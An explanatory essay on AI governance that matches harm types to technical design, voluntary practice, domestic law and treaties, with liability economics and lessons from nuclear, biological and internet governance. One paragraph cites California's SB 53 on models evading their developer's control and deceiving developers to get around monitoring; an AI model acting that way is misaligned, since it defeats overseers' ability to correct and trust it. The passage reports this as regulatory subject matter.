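# Matching the Type of Intervention to the Type of AI Harm

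## AI harms, four kinds of intervention, and what it means to match them

AI governance is the effort to reduce the harms of artificial intelligence while keeping its benefits. There are four broad kinds of intervention: changing how AI systems work, adopting good practice voluntarily, making binding law within one jurisdiction, and reaching agreements between states. Which of the four should lead depends on the harm, and AI harms differ considerably.

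Two American state laws address very different AI harms. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 dealt with biased automated decisions, such as those of a program that unfairly screens people out of jobs or loans. It never took effect, and the state has replaced it with a narrower law whose duties begin on January 1, 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). California's SB 53, of 2025, deals with catastrophes. Its threshold is a single incident in which a highly capable model contributes materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Journalists have called both of these landmark AI laws. In *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) worry that this shared description could persuade a legislature that one big AI bill is enough. It would not be enough, because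 a law like SB 53 does nothing for an unfairly rejected job applicant, and one like Colorado's act would not slow anyone seeking a weapon.

### The harms

Curl and Rozenshtein sort the harms from using AI into six categories. The misinformation and disinformation category covers fabricated content, from the 2023 picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket to sexual images of real people made without their consent. An example of bias in automated decisions is COMPAS, a program that American judges have used for years to score defendants' risk at sentencing, despite concerns that it treats racial groups and the sexes unequally. Privacy and surveillance harms can begin before a product exists. Clearview AI, for example, copied billions of photographs from sites such as Facebook to build a facial recognition tool, and by 2023 American police had run nearly a million searches on it.

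The other three categories are economic, security and psychological harms. Economic harms include lost work and the concentration of wealth, and fear of them helped cause the Hollywood writers' strike. Security threats range from fraudulent emails, which a language model can tailor to thousands of targets, to assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. As for psychological harms, several lawsuits allege that chatbots contributed to teenagers' suicides.

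The categories overlap. A shop that uses AI to charge each customer a different price may invade privacy to collect the data, overcharge people, and overcharge some racial groups more than others, all in one transaction. The list is also incomplete, since Curl and Rozenshtein set aside harms from making AI, such as pollution and the use of copyrighted work. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) lists ten harms, including environmental costs, a shift of power towards rival states, and poor performance, as when an engineer relies on a model that writes faulty code. Policymakers can choose an intervention without a perfect list, as long as the harm is stated specifically enough to tell whether it has become rarer.

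One more category is needed, for accidents in which the system itself acts against the wishes of the people operating it. California's SB 53 covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". It also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, if it does so outside a test and in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. These accidents need separate treatment because threats of punishment do less to prevent them. Unlike a fraudster, the operator of a runaway system already wants the harm to stop, and a lawsuit cannot deter the model. Liability may still push a developer to take more care beforehand.

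### The four kinds of intervention

*Technical design* means changing an AI system, or the things around it, to make a harm harder to cause or easier to withstand. For example, developers can change an image generator so that it embeds a watermark, a signal that lets software recognise its pictures as synthetic. Outside the system, better ventilation in public buildings would slow the spread of an engineered pathogen, whoever designed it.

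*Voluntary practice* covers the commitments, standards and routines that organisations adopt without a legal duty. For example, the major AI developers began publishing "frontier AI frameworks" before any law required it. In these documents, a company describes how it will check its frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds any.

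*Domestic regulation* means the binding rules of one jurisdiction, including liability in court. Illinois requires companies to get consent before collecting biometric data such as face scans. Clearview settled a lawsuit brought under that law and other states' privacy laws for $50 million. The European Union counts as one jurisdiction here because its regulations bind companies directly in every member state.

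*International agreement* means an arrangement between states, anything from a non-binding declaration to a treaty with inspections. The United Nations General Assembly's unanimous 2024 resolution on trustworthy AI is at the weak end of that range.

Real measures often combine these kinds of intervention. California's AI Transparency Act uses law to mandate a design feature by requiring developers of generative AI to provide watermarking. SB 53 turned a voluntary practice into a legal duty. The legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. Treaties also depend on domestic law. If countries agreed to tell one another about every very large training run, each would still need a statute requiring its own companies to report the information.

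The kind of intervention that should lead is the one that the reduction in harm mainly depends on. In the watermarking case, the law requires developers to act, but any reduction in harm has to come from the design. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that a determined person can remove a watermark, and that some freely available models never apply one. A bigger fine for developers would fix neither weakness.

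### The chain from chip to user

Any measure aimed at AI has to act on somebody. Curl and Rozenshtein group the possible targets by stage, using seven stages that follow the order in which an AI system is developed and deployed.

| Stage | Examples | A measure that acts there |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designers and manufacturers | NVIDIA, TSMC | Export controls on advanced chips |
| Cloud providers, which rent out computing power | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure | Identity checks on foreign customers |
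| Data suppliers | Data brokers, labelling firms such as Scale AI | Consent rules for biometric data |
| Model developers | OpenAI, Anthropic | Safety tests before release |
| Deployers, which turn models into products | HireVue (hiring), Character.AI (chatbots) | Limits on bias in hiring tools |
| Platforms, which connect AI outputs to the world | Amazon's marketplace, TaskRabbit, Meta | Identity checks on buyers of laboratory equipment |
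| Users | Banks, police forces, private individuals | Penalties for posting fake intimate images |

The stages are roles, and one company can fill several. Google rents out computing power, supplies data through YouTube, develops models at Google DeepMind and deploys them in its Gemini app.

Measures nearer the top of the table are *upstream* and those nearer the bottom are *downstream*. Upstream measures are attractive because they involve so few firms. By Curl and Rozenshtein's figures, NVIDIA has 80 to 95 per cent of the market for AI chip design, TSMC makes about 90 per cent of advanced chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies all of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the leading factories use. A *chokepoint* is a stage with so few actors that controlling them controls access. It gives a government some influence even over foreign or anonymous users whom no court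 could reach.

The drawback of restricting chips is that it affects harmless and harmful uses alike, because a chip seller cannot know whether the buyer will model the climate or design a weapon. Deployers and users know far more about the purpose. They can forbid one use and leave the rest alone, which matters because many capabilities become harmful only in context. For example, the skill that produces a fraudulent email also produces honest advertising copy. But there are many deployers and far more users, and someone has to monitor them.

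A single stage can allow more than one kind of intervention. At the chip stage, for example, a government can restrict exports by law, and engineers have proposed building components into chips that would reveal large training runs to regulators. States could one day use such components to check on each other under a treaty. Purely defensive measures, such as a building owner improving ventilation, belong to none of the seven stages in the table.

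### Mismatch and value conflict

A *regulatory mismatch* is a case in which complying with a measure would not materially reduce the harm it was meant to reduce. Guha and colleagues trace the idea to Stephen Breyer, who argued in a 1982 book on regulation that regulators sometimes fail because they have picked the wrong tool for the problem. Guha and colleagues borrow the term "alignment" from AI research, where it refers to the problem of getting a system to pursue what its makers value, and argue that regulation has an alignment problem too. Officials translate a value, such as privacy, into a written objective, and companies respond to the objective with some behaviour. Meaning can be lost at either step, and Guha and colleagues call the result vertical misalignment.

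Suppose the value is a stable climate and the objective is a tax on AI computing. The first step has gone wrong, because the tax does not cover other heavy users of energy. Guha and colleagues see strong reasons to prefer a general carbon tax, which is not specific to AI.

The second step can fail in ways that only a specialist would notice. Differential privacy is a method of adding random noise to statistics, so that a published result reveals little about whether any one person's record was in the data. How little depends on two numbers, ε and δ, which the engineer chooses. Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results. A procedure M is differentially private if

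Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

If δ is zero and ε is 0.1, one person's record can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.1, which is strong protection. If ε is 10, the limit rises to about 22,000, which is almost no protection. A company could use either setting and still comply with a law that required only "differential privacy".

Testing for mismatch means assuming full compliance with a measure and working out what would then happen to the harm. A measure can also fail for two other reasons. Companies may ignore a rule that would have worked, which is a failure of enforcement, or they may be unable to follow it. In 2024, for example, experts disagreed about whether anyone could reliably watermark AI-written text, so a rule requiring it might have been impossible to follow.

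Whether an intervention matches a harm can change with the technology. Guha and colleagues' leading example was biological weapons. They compared ChatGPT's answers on the subject with Wikipedia and found that the two gave substantially similar pointers. They suspected that restrictions on language models might be aimed at the wrong target while laboratories and suppliers of materials went unmonitored. They also noted that an adversary shut out of large open models could turn to smaller or proprietary ones. This second argument has held up better than the first, which depended on what chatbots could do in 2023, because models have since become much more capable.

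Researchers writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute distinguish a hazard, the possibility of future harm, from harm that has actually happened, and argue that reducing hazards one component at a time may leave the harm unchanged. They draw an analogy to Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people. The authorities afterwards built a $14.5 billion flood control system, though weakened public services and other failing infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. Similarly, a developer may filter a chatbot's outputs but overlook users whose conversations run so long that its safety training becomes less effective. The researchers would therefore start with the harm and trace its causes. Defenders of rules for models reply that one change at the model stage can reduce risk in every product built on that model. This is a real advantage where the model contributes most of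 the danger, and tracing the causes would also show whether it does.

A related problem, *value conflict*, arises when a measure works as intended but damages something else that people care about. Guha and colleagues call this horizontal misalignment. For example, the Privacy Act of 1974 tells American federal agencies to collect as little personal data as they can, but an agency that does not know the race of the people it serves will struggle to discover whether it treats them equally. When a presidential order required agencies to look for such disparities, 21 of 25 reported that data problems hindered them. A better-drafted rule may fix a mismatch, but it cannot remove the conflict between collecting this data and protecting privacy, so somebody has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

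### Dual-use technology

AI belongs to an older class of *dual-use technologies*, which serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends, often civilian and military ones. The same model can help make a vaccine or a pathogen. Definitions differ on borderline cases, as Harris, Acton and Lin show in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*. The European Commission and the United States government ask whether an item has both civil and military uses. The US National Academy of Sciences, writing about biology in 2004, focused on the user, who may pursue human betterment or bioterrorism. A group at the University of Maryland also included research that causes harm by accident. This broadest definition fits AI best because it covers systems that escape control as well as people who misuse them.

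Governments have only a few years' experience of regulating advanced AI, but they have been trying to contain nuclear technology since 1945 and biological weapons since the late 1960s. That is long enough for some arrangements to have succeeded and others to have publicly failed. The record also includes false alarms. In 2010, after a company announced a life form with a computer-designed genome, Congress held a hearing and commentators feared that amateurs would soon make weapons at home. Guha and colleagues observe that these doomsday scenarios had not come true by 2024.

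None of this provides a ready-made model for AI. Harris and colleagues conclude that no single approach suits even the three technologies they study: nuclear, biological and information technology. Deterrence has helped prevent nuclear war for decades, partly because relatively few actors have the technology. It is much less effective against biological attacks and cyberattacks, where the means are widespread and the victim may never learn whom to retaliate against.

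## Describing the harm before choosing an intervention

The terms "AI bias" and "AI misuse" are too vague to guide the choice of an intervention. A usable description of a harm covers who gets hurt, how it happens, and who could have prevented it. Seven questions then help narrow the choice. Most come from Curl and Rozenshtein, who warn that such considerations often conflict.

| Question | If yes | If no |
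|---|---|---|
| Can anyone undo the harm? | Correction or compensation afterwards may be enough | Prevent it beforehand |
| Does it arrive slowly enough for someone to respond? | Monitor it, and adjust the rules as evidence comes in | Have safeguards ready in advance |
| Can someone recognise it without knowing the context? | Act upstream, on chips or models | Act downstream, on deployers, platforms or users |
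| Can one party clearly prevent it most cheaply? | Make that party responsible | Divide the duty among several |
| Can an outsider see whether a company is complying? | A binding rule can work | Pay for audits and protect whistleblowers, or regulate something easier to see |
| Can a court reach the wrongdoer and make it pay? | Liability can deter | Use safety rules, chokepoints or defences, and perhaps an international agreement if the wrongdoer is abroad |
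| Would the harm remain if the system worked perfectly? | Restrict or forbid the use | Improve the system |

### Time, context and cost

Lawyers call measures that act before a harm *ex ante* and measures that act after it *ex post*. Testing a model before release is ex ante, and taking down a fake video is ex post. Liability has elements of both, because it compensates the victim afterwards and the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to be careful beforehand.

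An ex post remedy comes too late for a death or for votes changed by a fake recording, because nobody can reverse them. But a bank can reconsider a loan it wrongly refused. Prevention requires someone to predict the harm, and AI has so many uses that a preventive rule will probably restrict harmless ones too. Waiting lets regulators learn from real cases, but people get hurt in the meantime. They may never recover their losses, because suing is slow and expensive, and a harm can be large in total yet too small for any one victim to take to court. Reversibility is therefore a reason to wait only if someone is likely to reverse the harm.

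Harms also differ in how quickly they happen. An attack on a power grid, or a deepfake released two days before an election, leaves hardly any time to respond. A biased lending program does its damage over years, which gives regulators time to act, but they may miss the pattern unless someone collects the data.

Sexual images of children are harmful regardless of who makes them or why, so a developer can train a model to refuse every request for them. But a fabricated picture of a politician may be satire or deception, depending on how people share it. Someone close to where it is shared has to judge which it is, and may lack the staff to do that well or any reason to try.

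A basic principle of accident law places responsibility for a harm on the *least-cost avoider*, the party able to prevent it most cheaply. This party can be difficult to identify. Suppose a chatbot invents plausible medical advice and a user follows it. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added warnings, a platform could have labelled the text, and the user could have checked with a doctor. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that developers and deployers may be best placed to prevent unpredictable failures like this one, but that the principle may favour targeting the user in cases of deliberate misuse. For sexual images of children, they would consider making every company in the chain liable for the whole harm, so that each has a reason to prevent it.

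A legislature does not have to allocate responsibility perfectly if companies can bargain over it. Weil and Arnold (2025), commenting on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, would give developers, users and the firms between them wide freedom to shift liability by contract. A developer could then pay a deployer to take on a risk that the deployer can control more cheaply. Weil and Arnold make an exception for harm to third parties, which is an *externality*, a cost that falls on people other than whoever caused it. The victim of an AI-assisted attack, for example, has no contract with the developer and had no chance to negotiate one.

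The least-cost avoider may also be someone the law cannot reach. A scammer could prevent a fraud at no cost by not committing it, but an anonymous scammer in another country will ignore any duty a legislature imposes. The platform that carries the message or the bank that transfers the money may then have to prevent the fraud, even though doing so costs them more.

Governments can regulate some companies but have difficulty checking whether they comply. An official can easily establish whether a developer submitted a model for review or whether a shipment of chips crossed a border. Checking whether a developer's internal practices match its public promises is much harder, and regulators depend on audits, investigations and whistleblowers to do it. They also need legal authority, technical expertise and a budget. Curl and Rozenshtein think an unenforceable rule may be worse than none, because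 it burdens the companies that obey it and gives everyone else the false impression that the industry is being overseen.

Weil (2024), in *The Limits of Liability*, points out that the law shields many government agencies from lawsuits, and that officials respond more to political incentives than to financial ones. The threat of damages would therefore do little to restrain a police force that misuses facial recognition.

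### Liability or safety regulation

Two of the main legal tools are liability, which makes an injurer pay for harm after it occurs, and safety regulation, which requires precautions beforehand. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) is still a standard starting point for comparing them. It identifies four factors that determine which is better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer may escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

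Liability leaves the injurer to choose the precaution, which is an advantage when the injurer understands the risk better than a regulator would. Weil and Arnold think AI companies often do. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, explains that liability also makes use of what victims know about how they were harmed. A pedestrian hit by a driverless car knows what happened, but a job applicant screened out by a program may never learn that a program was involved. An agency with the power to inspect employers would be more likely to find out.

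Liability gives an injurer too little reason to be careful if it cannot pay for the whole harm or has a good chance of avoiding a lawsuit, perhaps because nobody can trace the harm back to it. Both problems favour regulation, which can apply before an accident and does not depend on identifying who caused it.

Liability is often cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts act only when harm occurs, while inspectors have to check careful and careless firms alike. Shavell (2012) added that courts should look at each firm's conduct in more detail than regulators do, because they have fewer cases to examine. But individual lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that reaches a victim. Regulation could easily be cheaper for a harm that occurs thousands of times a day.

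The four determinants can conflict. For a rare catastrophe, administrative cost favours liability, but ability to pay favours regulation. Ability to pay should count for more here, since there is no point in saving money on a system that fails to deter. Shavell concluded in 1984 that existing law broadly followed this logic. It left ordinary accidents mainly to liability and regulated serious hazards to health and the environment, and AI produces harms of both kinds.

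### A worked example

Suppose a company could cut the chance of a $100 million accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent by spending $200,000 on care, such as more thorough testing. The expected harm (probability multiplied by size) would fall from $1 million to $500,000. Society would avoid $500,000 in expected harm for $200,000, so the company ought to take care.

Now suppose the company has only $10 million in assets and would owe damages for any accident, careless or not. It cannot lose more than $10 million, so care reduces its expected damages from $100,000 to $50,000. Care costs $200,000 and saves only $50,000, so the company takes none. The precaution would pay for itself only if the company had at least $40 million in assets. Economists call such a company *judgment-proof* because it cannot pay for the full harm it may cause, so liability deters it too little.

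Halving the chance of a lawsuit halves whatever the company saves by taking care:

| Who bears the cost | Expected cost without care | Expected cost with care | Saving from care | Worth $200,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Yes |
| Company that can pay in full, always sued | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Yes |
| Company that can pay in full, sued half the time | $500,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 | Yes, narrowly |
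| Company with $10 million, always sued | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | No |
| Company with $10 million, sued half the time | $50,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | No |

Courts can correct for missed lawsuits by raising damages. If injurers pay only half the time, Shavell's formula doubles the award, in this case from $100 million to $200 million. That restores the full $500,000 incentive for a company rich enough to pay, but makes no difference to the company with $10 million, which could not have paid the original award.

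One answer to the second problem is compulsory insurance. Full cover for this accident, at a fair price, would cost $1 million without care and $500,000 with it, so the company would gain by spending the $200,000 on care. But if the insurer can't tell whether the company is taking care, it will charge the same premium either way and the incentive disappears. Another answer is to require a minimum level of assets, although Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that financial requirements like these may shut out some small firms whose activities are worth having. Weil and Arnold add that insurance probably won't work without liability, because a company that never has to pay for the harm has little to insure against.

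Safety regulation avoids the problem by penalising the missing precaution instead of the accident. If a company that skips the testing faces a one-in-ten chance of detection and a $3 million fine, it loses $300,000 on average. That is more than the testing costs, and even the company with $10 million could pay the fine. With smaller fines, the chance of detection has to be higher. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) points out that California's SB 53 limits financial penalties to $1 million, so a $200,000 precaution is worth taking only if the chance of detection is above one in five. Tripling the fine raises the average loss as much as tripling the chance of detection does. But according to the deterrence research that Curl and Rozenshtein cite, the certainty of punishment matters far more than its severity, so it may be better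 to spend money on inspectors.

Whether a company is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owes, depends on the size of the harm as well as the company. A very large developer could pay for $1 billion in property damage, the threshold in SB 53, but a start-up could not. If an accident killed a million people and courts awarded $10 million for each death, the damages would be $10 trillion, which even the large developer could not pay. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* observes that once damages would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets. The essay proposes punitive damages as a remedy, but courts would have to award them for smaller accidents that a company survives, since a bankrupt company cannot pay them either.

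### What expert judgement can add

The example assumed that everyone knew the probabilities. Nobody knows them for most AI harms, and one substitute is to ask experts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025; 214 people completed all three.

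The survey covered 24 risks, and for most questions the experts rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are, with no further AI-specific measures. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI".

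Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities (12 per cent), weapons and cyberattacks (12), environmental harm (12), inequality and unemployment (11), and the centralisation of power (11). None of the 24 fell below 5 per cent. Some estimates fell sharply, from 21.5 to 12 per cent for dangerous capabilities and from about 17 to 7 per cent for competition between developers or states.

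The experts considered AI users and the general public to be the most exposed to harm, but assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. This counts against measures that mainly expect people to protect themselves. The scores don't identify the least-cost avoider, however, because Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, and collected a single score for all three. A company may also be a convenient place to intervene without being much to blame. The suppliers of computing power and data received comparatively low scores, yet chips and cloud computing are where a government can most easily find a chokepoint.

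The probabilities are averages of opinion, not measured frequencies. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and 79 per cent came from Europe or North America. For some risks, as few as 34 experts answered. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. The definitions also put $100 billion in losses at the same level of harm as a million deaths. Adding the probabilities together would not give the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the experts did not estimate that and the catastrophes are probably correlated.

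A more serious problem for choosing an intervention is that nobody knows what the experts meant by "pragmatic mitigations". Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because they feared that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would distort the answers. They acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. One might have pictured mandatory testing and another a treaty. The fall from 21.5 to 12 per cent therefore does not estimate the effect of any actual policy. The risks that started highest also tended to fall furthest, which could mean that experts find them easier to reduce, that work on them has already begun, or that they had further to fall. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost. The results can help a government decide which harms to examine first, but not which of the four kinds of intervention to use.

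### Harms that do not fit a risk assessment

Asking how likely and how severe a harm is already treats it as a risk to be managed. Kaminski (2023) argues in *The Developing Law of AI* that this choice has consequences. Risk regulation, as Kaminski uses the term, tries to measure and reduce risks, and accepts what remains in return for a technology's benefits. Its usual tool in AI law is the impact assessment, in which an organisation documents a system's risks before releasing it. Kaminski sees why lawmakers like this approach. Many AI harms affect whole groups of people, and an individual victim may struggle to prove what caused them, which makes lawsuits difficult.

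Officials tend to reduce the harms they can measure. An agency assessing a facial recognition system can count how often it misidentifies people, but it has no comparable number for what happens to a society when the police can follow anyone through a city. The agency may therefore correct the errors, which makes the system fairer to the people it used to misidentify but also better at surveillance. Kaminski borrows the term "techno-correctionism" from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin for this habit of repairing a technology without asking whether anyone should use it.

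Regulators also find it hard to admit what they do not know. Kaminski gives the example of American nuclear regulators who assumed that solid waste would stay where it was buried. The rock at the site had fractures that let water through, and water can carry plutonium. People who assess the impact of AI can make the same mistake if they treat a risk they cannot estimate as if it were zero.

Finally, risk regulation usually gives injured people no compensation and no way to challenge a decision. Lawsuits can provide both, and they sometimes uncover documents that a regulator never saw. Kaminski would keep risk regulation and add other tools to it, including bans, revocable licences, and liability. The criticism applies most strongly to the voluntary frameworks of the time, such as those of Singapore and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The draft of the European Union's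 AI Act that Kaminski examined already prohibited some uses.

The last question in the table can be used to apply this criticism to a particular harm. If hiring software rejects qualified women because it was trained on data from a male workforce, better data and testing may reduce the harm. If the harm is that the police can track everyone in a public square, a more accurate system makes it worse, and the decision is whether to allow that use at all.

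## Checking the record of other dual-use technologies

Proposals for governing AI often borrow from an older technology. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The same year Mozilla published a joint statement supporting openness and broad access, much like the norms of the early internet. The Future of Life Institute asked AI developers to pause some of their work, as geneticists had done in the 1970s. Each precedent succeeded under particular conditions, and copying one makes sense only if the AI harm in question meets the same conditions.

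An analyst can test a precedent by first identifying its mechanism, meaning who had to stop doing something or reveal something, and who checked. The analyst then identifies the features of the technology that made this possible or prevented it, and sees whether the AI harm shares them. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering in this way. The features include the resources needed to compete, the physical assets that someone could control, the seriousness of the risks, the extent of agreement about them, and whether the main uses are public or private. Past cases suggest adding two more: how much a government gives up by accepting a control, and whether an inspector can tell harmful activity from legitimate activity.

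### Nuclear weapons

In the 1960s President John F. Kennedy predicted that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever acquired them, although dozens could have. One of the ten, South Africa, later dismantled its arsenal.

Nuclear weapons can be controlled largely because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, and both are difficult and expensive to make. When Harris and colleagues published their comparison in 2016, 15 countries had plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, and fewer than ten supplied the technology. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and open their civilian nuclear sites to IAEA inspectors. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology. The IAEA cannot punish countries itself, but if its board concludes that a country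 has broken the rules, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise military action.

The United States first tried to control knowledge. A 1946 law banned the exchange of information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy. But Soviet spies had already obtained secrets from the wartime bomb project, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Vermeer points out that nobody can reverse the loss of a secret, and that determined researchers can rediscover a secret even if it never leaks. Later efforts concentrated on what outsiders could monitor, such as fissile material, weapons tests and missiles.

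Inspection has limits too. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how Iran began secretly investing in its nuclear programme around 2000. IAEA inspectors established that Iran had broken its obligations only after an Iranian opposition group exposed the work in 2002. In 2015 Iran accepted limits and closer inspection in exchange for relief from sanctions. Iran had been complying with that deal, but began to comply less after the United States left it in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. New START, a treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, allowed each side to inspect the other's. Russia halted the inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine.

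The treaty may not be the reason so few states have nuclear weapons. Kennedy may have guessed too high, and Harris and colleagues note that deterrence and defence helped convince some countries that they did not need a bomb. Atoms for Peace, an American programme of the 1950s that spread civilian nuclear technology, probably sped up proliferation, though it also produced much of the system that now restrains it. The record better supports the narrower claim that inspection can work where inspectors have a scarce material to track.

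Training a frontier model also requires large numbers of advanced chips, which are scarce and expensive, so the nuclear precedent is somewhat relevant there. It is almost irrelevant to biased hiring software. Thousands of employers use such software, none of them needs any unusual material, and an inspector could not tell from an office visit how it treats applicants.

### Chemical and biological weapons

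The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, had to ban chemical weapons without closing the chemical industry. It sorts chemicals into three schedules by how much legitimate use they have, with the strictest rules for those that have hardly any. Members declare their stockpiles and relevant plants. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit the plants and verify the destruction of the weapons. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection, which may begin within 12 hours. The accused country cannot refuse the inspection, but the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can block it by a three-quarters vote.

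Governments also had fairly little to lose by giving up chemical and biological weapons. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI governance with arms control, argues that these weapons are unreliable and hard to control, and that conventional weapons can achieve most of the same military objectives. AI is far more valuable to a state, militarily and commercially. Harris and colleagues conclude from the cases of nuclear, biological and cyber weapons that governments rarely restrict themselves unless they see a serious danger to human life or receive something worthwhile in return.

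Syria joined the convention in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons. The OPCW's investigations verified the violations, but enforcement failed. OPCW members suspended Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia used its Security Council veto to block more serious measures against the Syrian government.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. Members are supposed to submit annual reports on things like their laboratories, vaccine plants and disease outbreaks, and a support unit with three full-time staff manages the process. The Soviet Union signed the convention but ran a secret weapons programme, Biopreparat, from 1973 to 1991. It employed more than 50,000 people, stockpiled anthrax and smallpox, and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. Western governments learned how large it was only after two of its scientists defected, Vladimir Pasechnik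 in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992. Biopreparat also casts some doubt on the claim that biological weapons have little military value, since a superpower thought them worth that much effort.

In 1991, a group of experts began studying ways to verify the biological weapons treaty, but the United States rejected a proposed protocol in 2001. Its ambassador objected that a violator could still hide work in "legitimately undeclared facilities". American biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies had also opposed on-site inspections, and Wasil and colleagues mention concern about proprietary information.

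Wasil and colleagues conclude from the contrast between the two treaties that any international agreement on AI will need robust verification. They are probably right, but the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of verification, because the technologies differ too. Chemical inspectors can visit declared plants, whereas dangerous pathogens exist in government, university and company laboratories in many countries. By 2016, a group of exporting states controlled more than 125 pathogens and toxins. An inspectorate modeled exactly on the OPCW might therefore have missed Biopreparat.

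If states agreed to limit the largest AI training runs, inspectors could start with buildings full of chips. They would have no comparable place to visit to check an agreement not to use AI for propaganda.

### Rules made by scientists and engineers

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Some feared that an altered microbe might spread and cause cancer, so leading researchers stopped certain experiments, and a committee asked colleagues around the world to do the same. In 1975 about 140 people, including lawyers, journalists and officials, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that the research should resume under specific restrictions, and American guidelines reflected their recommendations that year. Paul Berg, one of the organisers, later wrote that all academic and industrial laboratories had observed the pause.

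Vermeer attributes this success to a fairly small community with shared norms, which faced a narrow and mostly technical safety problem. Researchers also trusted bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences to bring them together. But an agreement among scientists could not bind a secret state programme. When five Soviet scientists attended the conference and joined its consensus, Biopreparat had already been running for about two years.

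Scientists had much less success in restraining the editing of human embryos. By 2013 they had developed CRISPR-Cas9, a precise editing tool that could alter a person's DNA in ways that their children would inherit. Researchers soon called for a moratorium on this use. In 2018 a Chinese scientist nevertheless announced the birth of the first babies from edited embryos. The work violated Chinese regulations, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison, but other researchers had known about the work and failed to stop it. When some scientists called for another moratorium in 2019, many leading colleagues thought it unnecessary and unhelpful.

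The disagreement this time was partly ethical. Biologists could settle how securely to contain a microbe, but they had no comparable expertise in whether parents may make changes that their descendants inherit. More people also had a stake in the decision, and the commercial interests were larger. The AI pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023 resembled this case more than it resembled Asilomar. Developers disagreed about the danger, and according to Vermeer even many of those who signed the proposal ignored it.

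The early internet is the most successful example of private rule-making. The US government paid for the initial research and was one of the first customers, but left the technical decisions to engineers, who circulated their ideas openly in documents called Requests for Comments. In 1995 the government stopped funding the network's main public backbone and private companies took over. Bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force still write the standards. Leaving these decisions to engineers meant the government gave up some influence. The task force once refused an American request for protocol changes that would make lawful surveillance easier, arguing that they would harm security and privacy.

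Internet standards need little enforcement, because a computer that ignores them cannot communicate with the rest of the network. Most AI safety measures lack this advantage, since a company that skips a safety test can still sell its model and may reach the market sooner. The internet's early developers also saw no serious danger to human life in their work, and Vermeer would apply their approach only to AI that poses minimal risks. The approach might suit a common format for recording where an image came from, since such a format is useful only if different companies' software can read it.

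Even in this favourable case, some problems appeared only once they were hard to fix. Vermeer suggests that a different design for the internet's address system might have made censorship harder. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are hard to foresee while the technology is still easy to change.

### Export controls on encryption

Until the 1970s, encryption was almost entirely a government activity. Academics then invented public-key cryptography, which allows people to communicate securely without first sharing a secret. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, worried that it would no longer be able to read them. It tried and failed to stop public funding of the research. In 1979 it began discussing the problem openly with academics, and they agreed on limited security review. This worked while encryption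 had few commercial uses.

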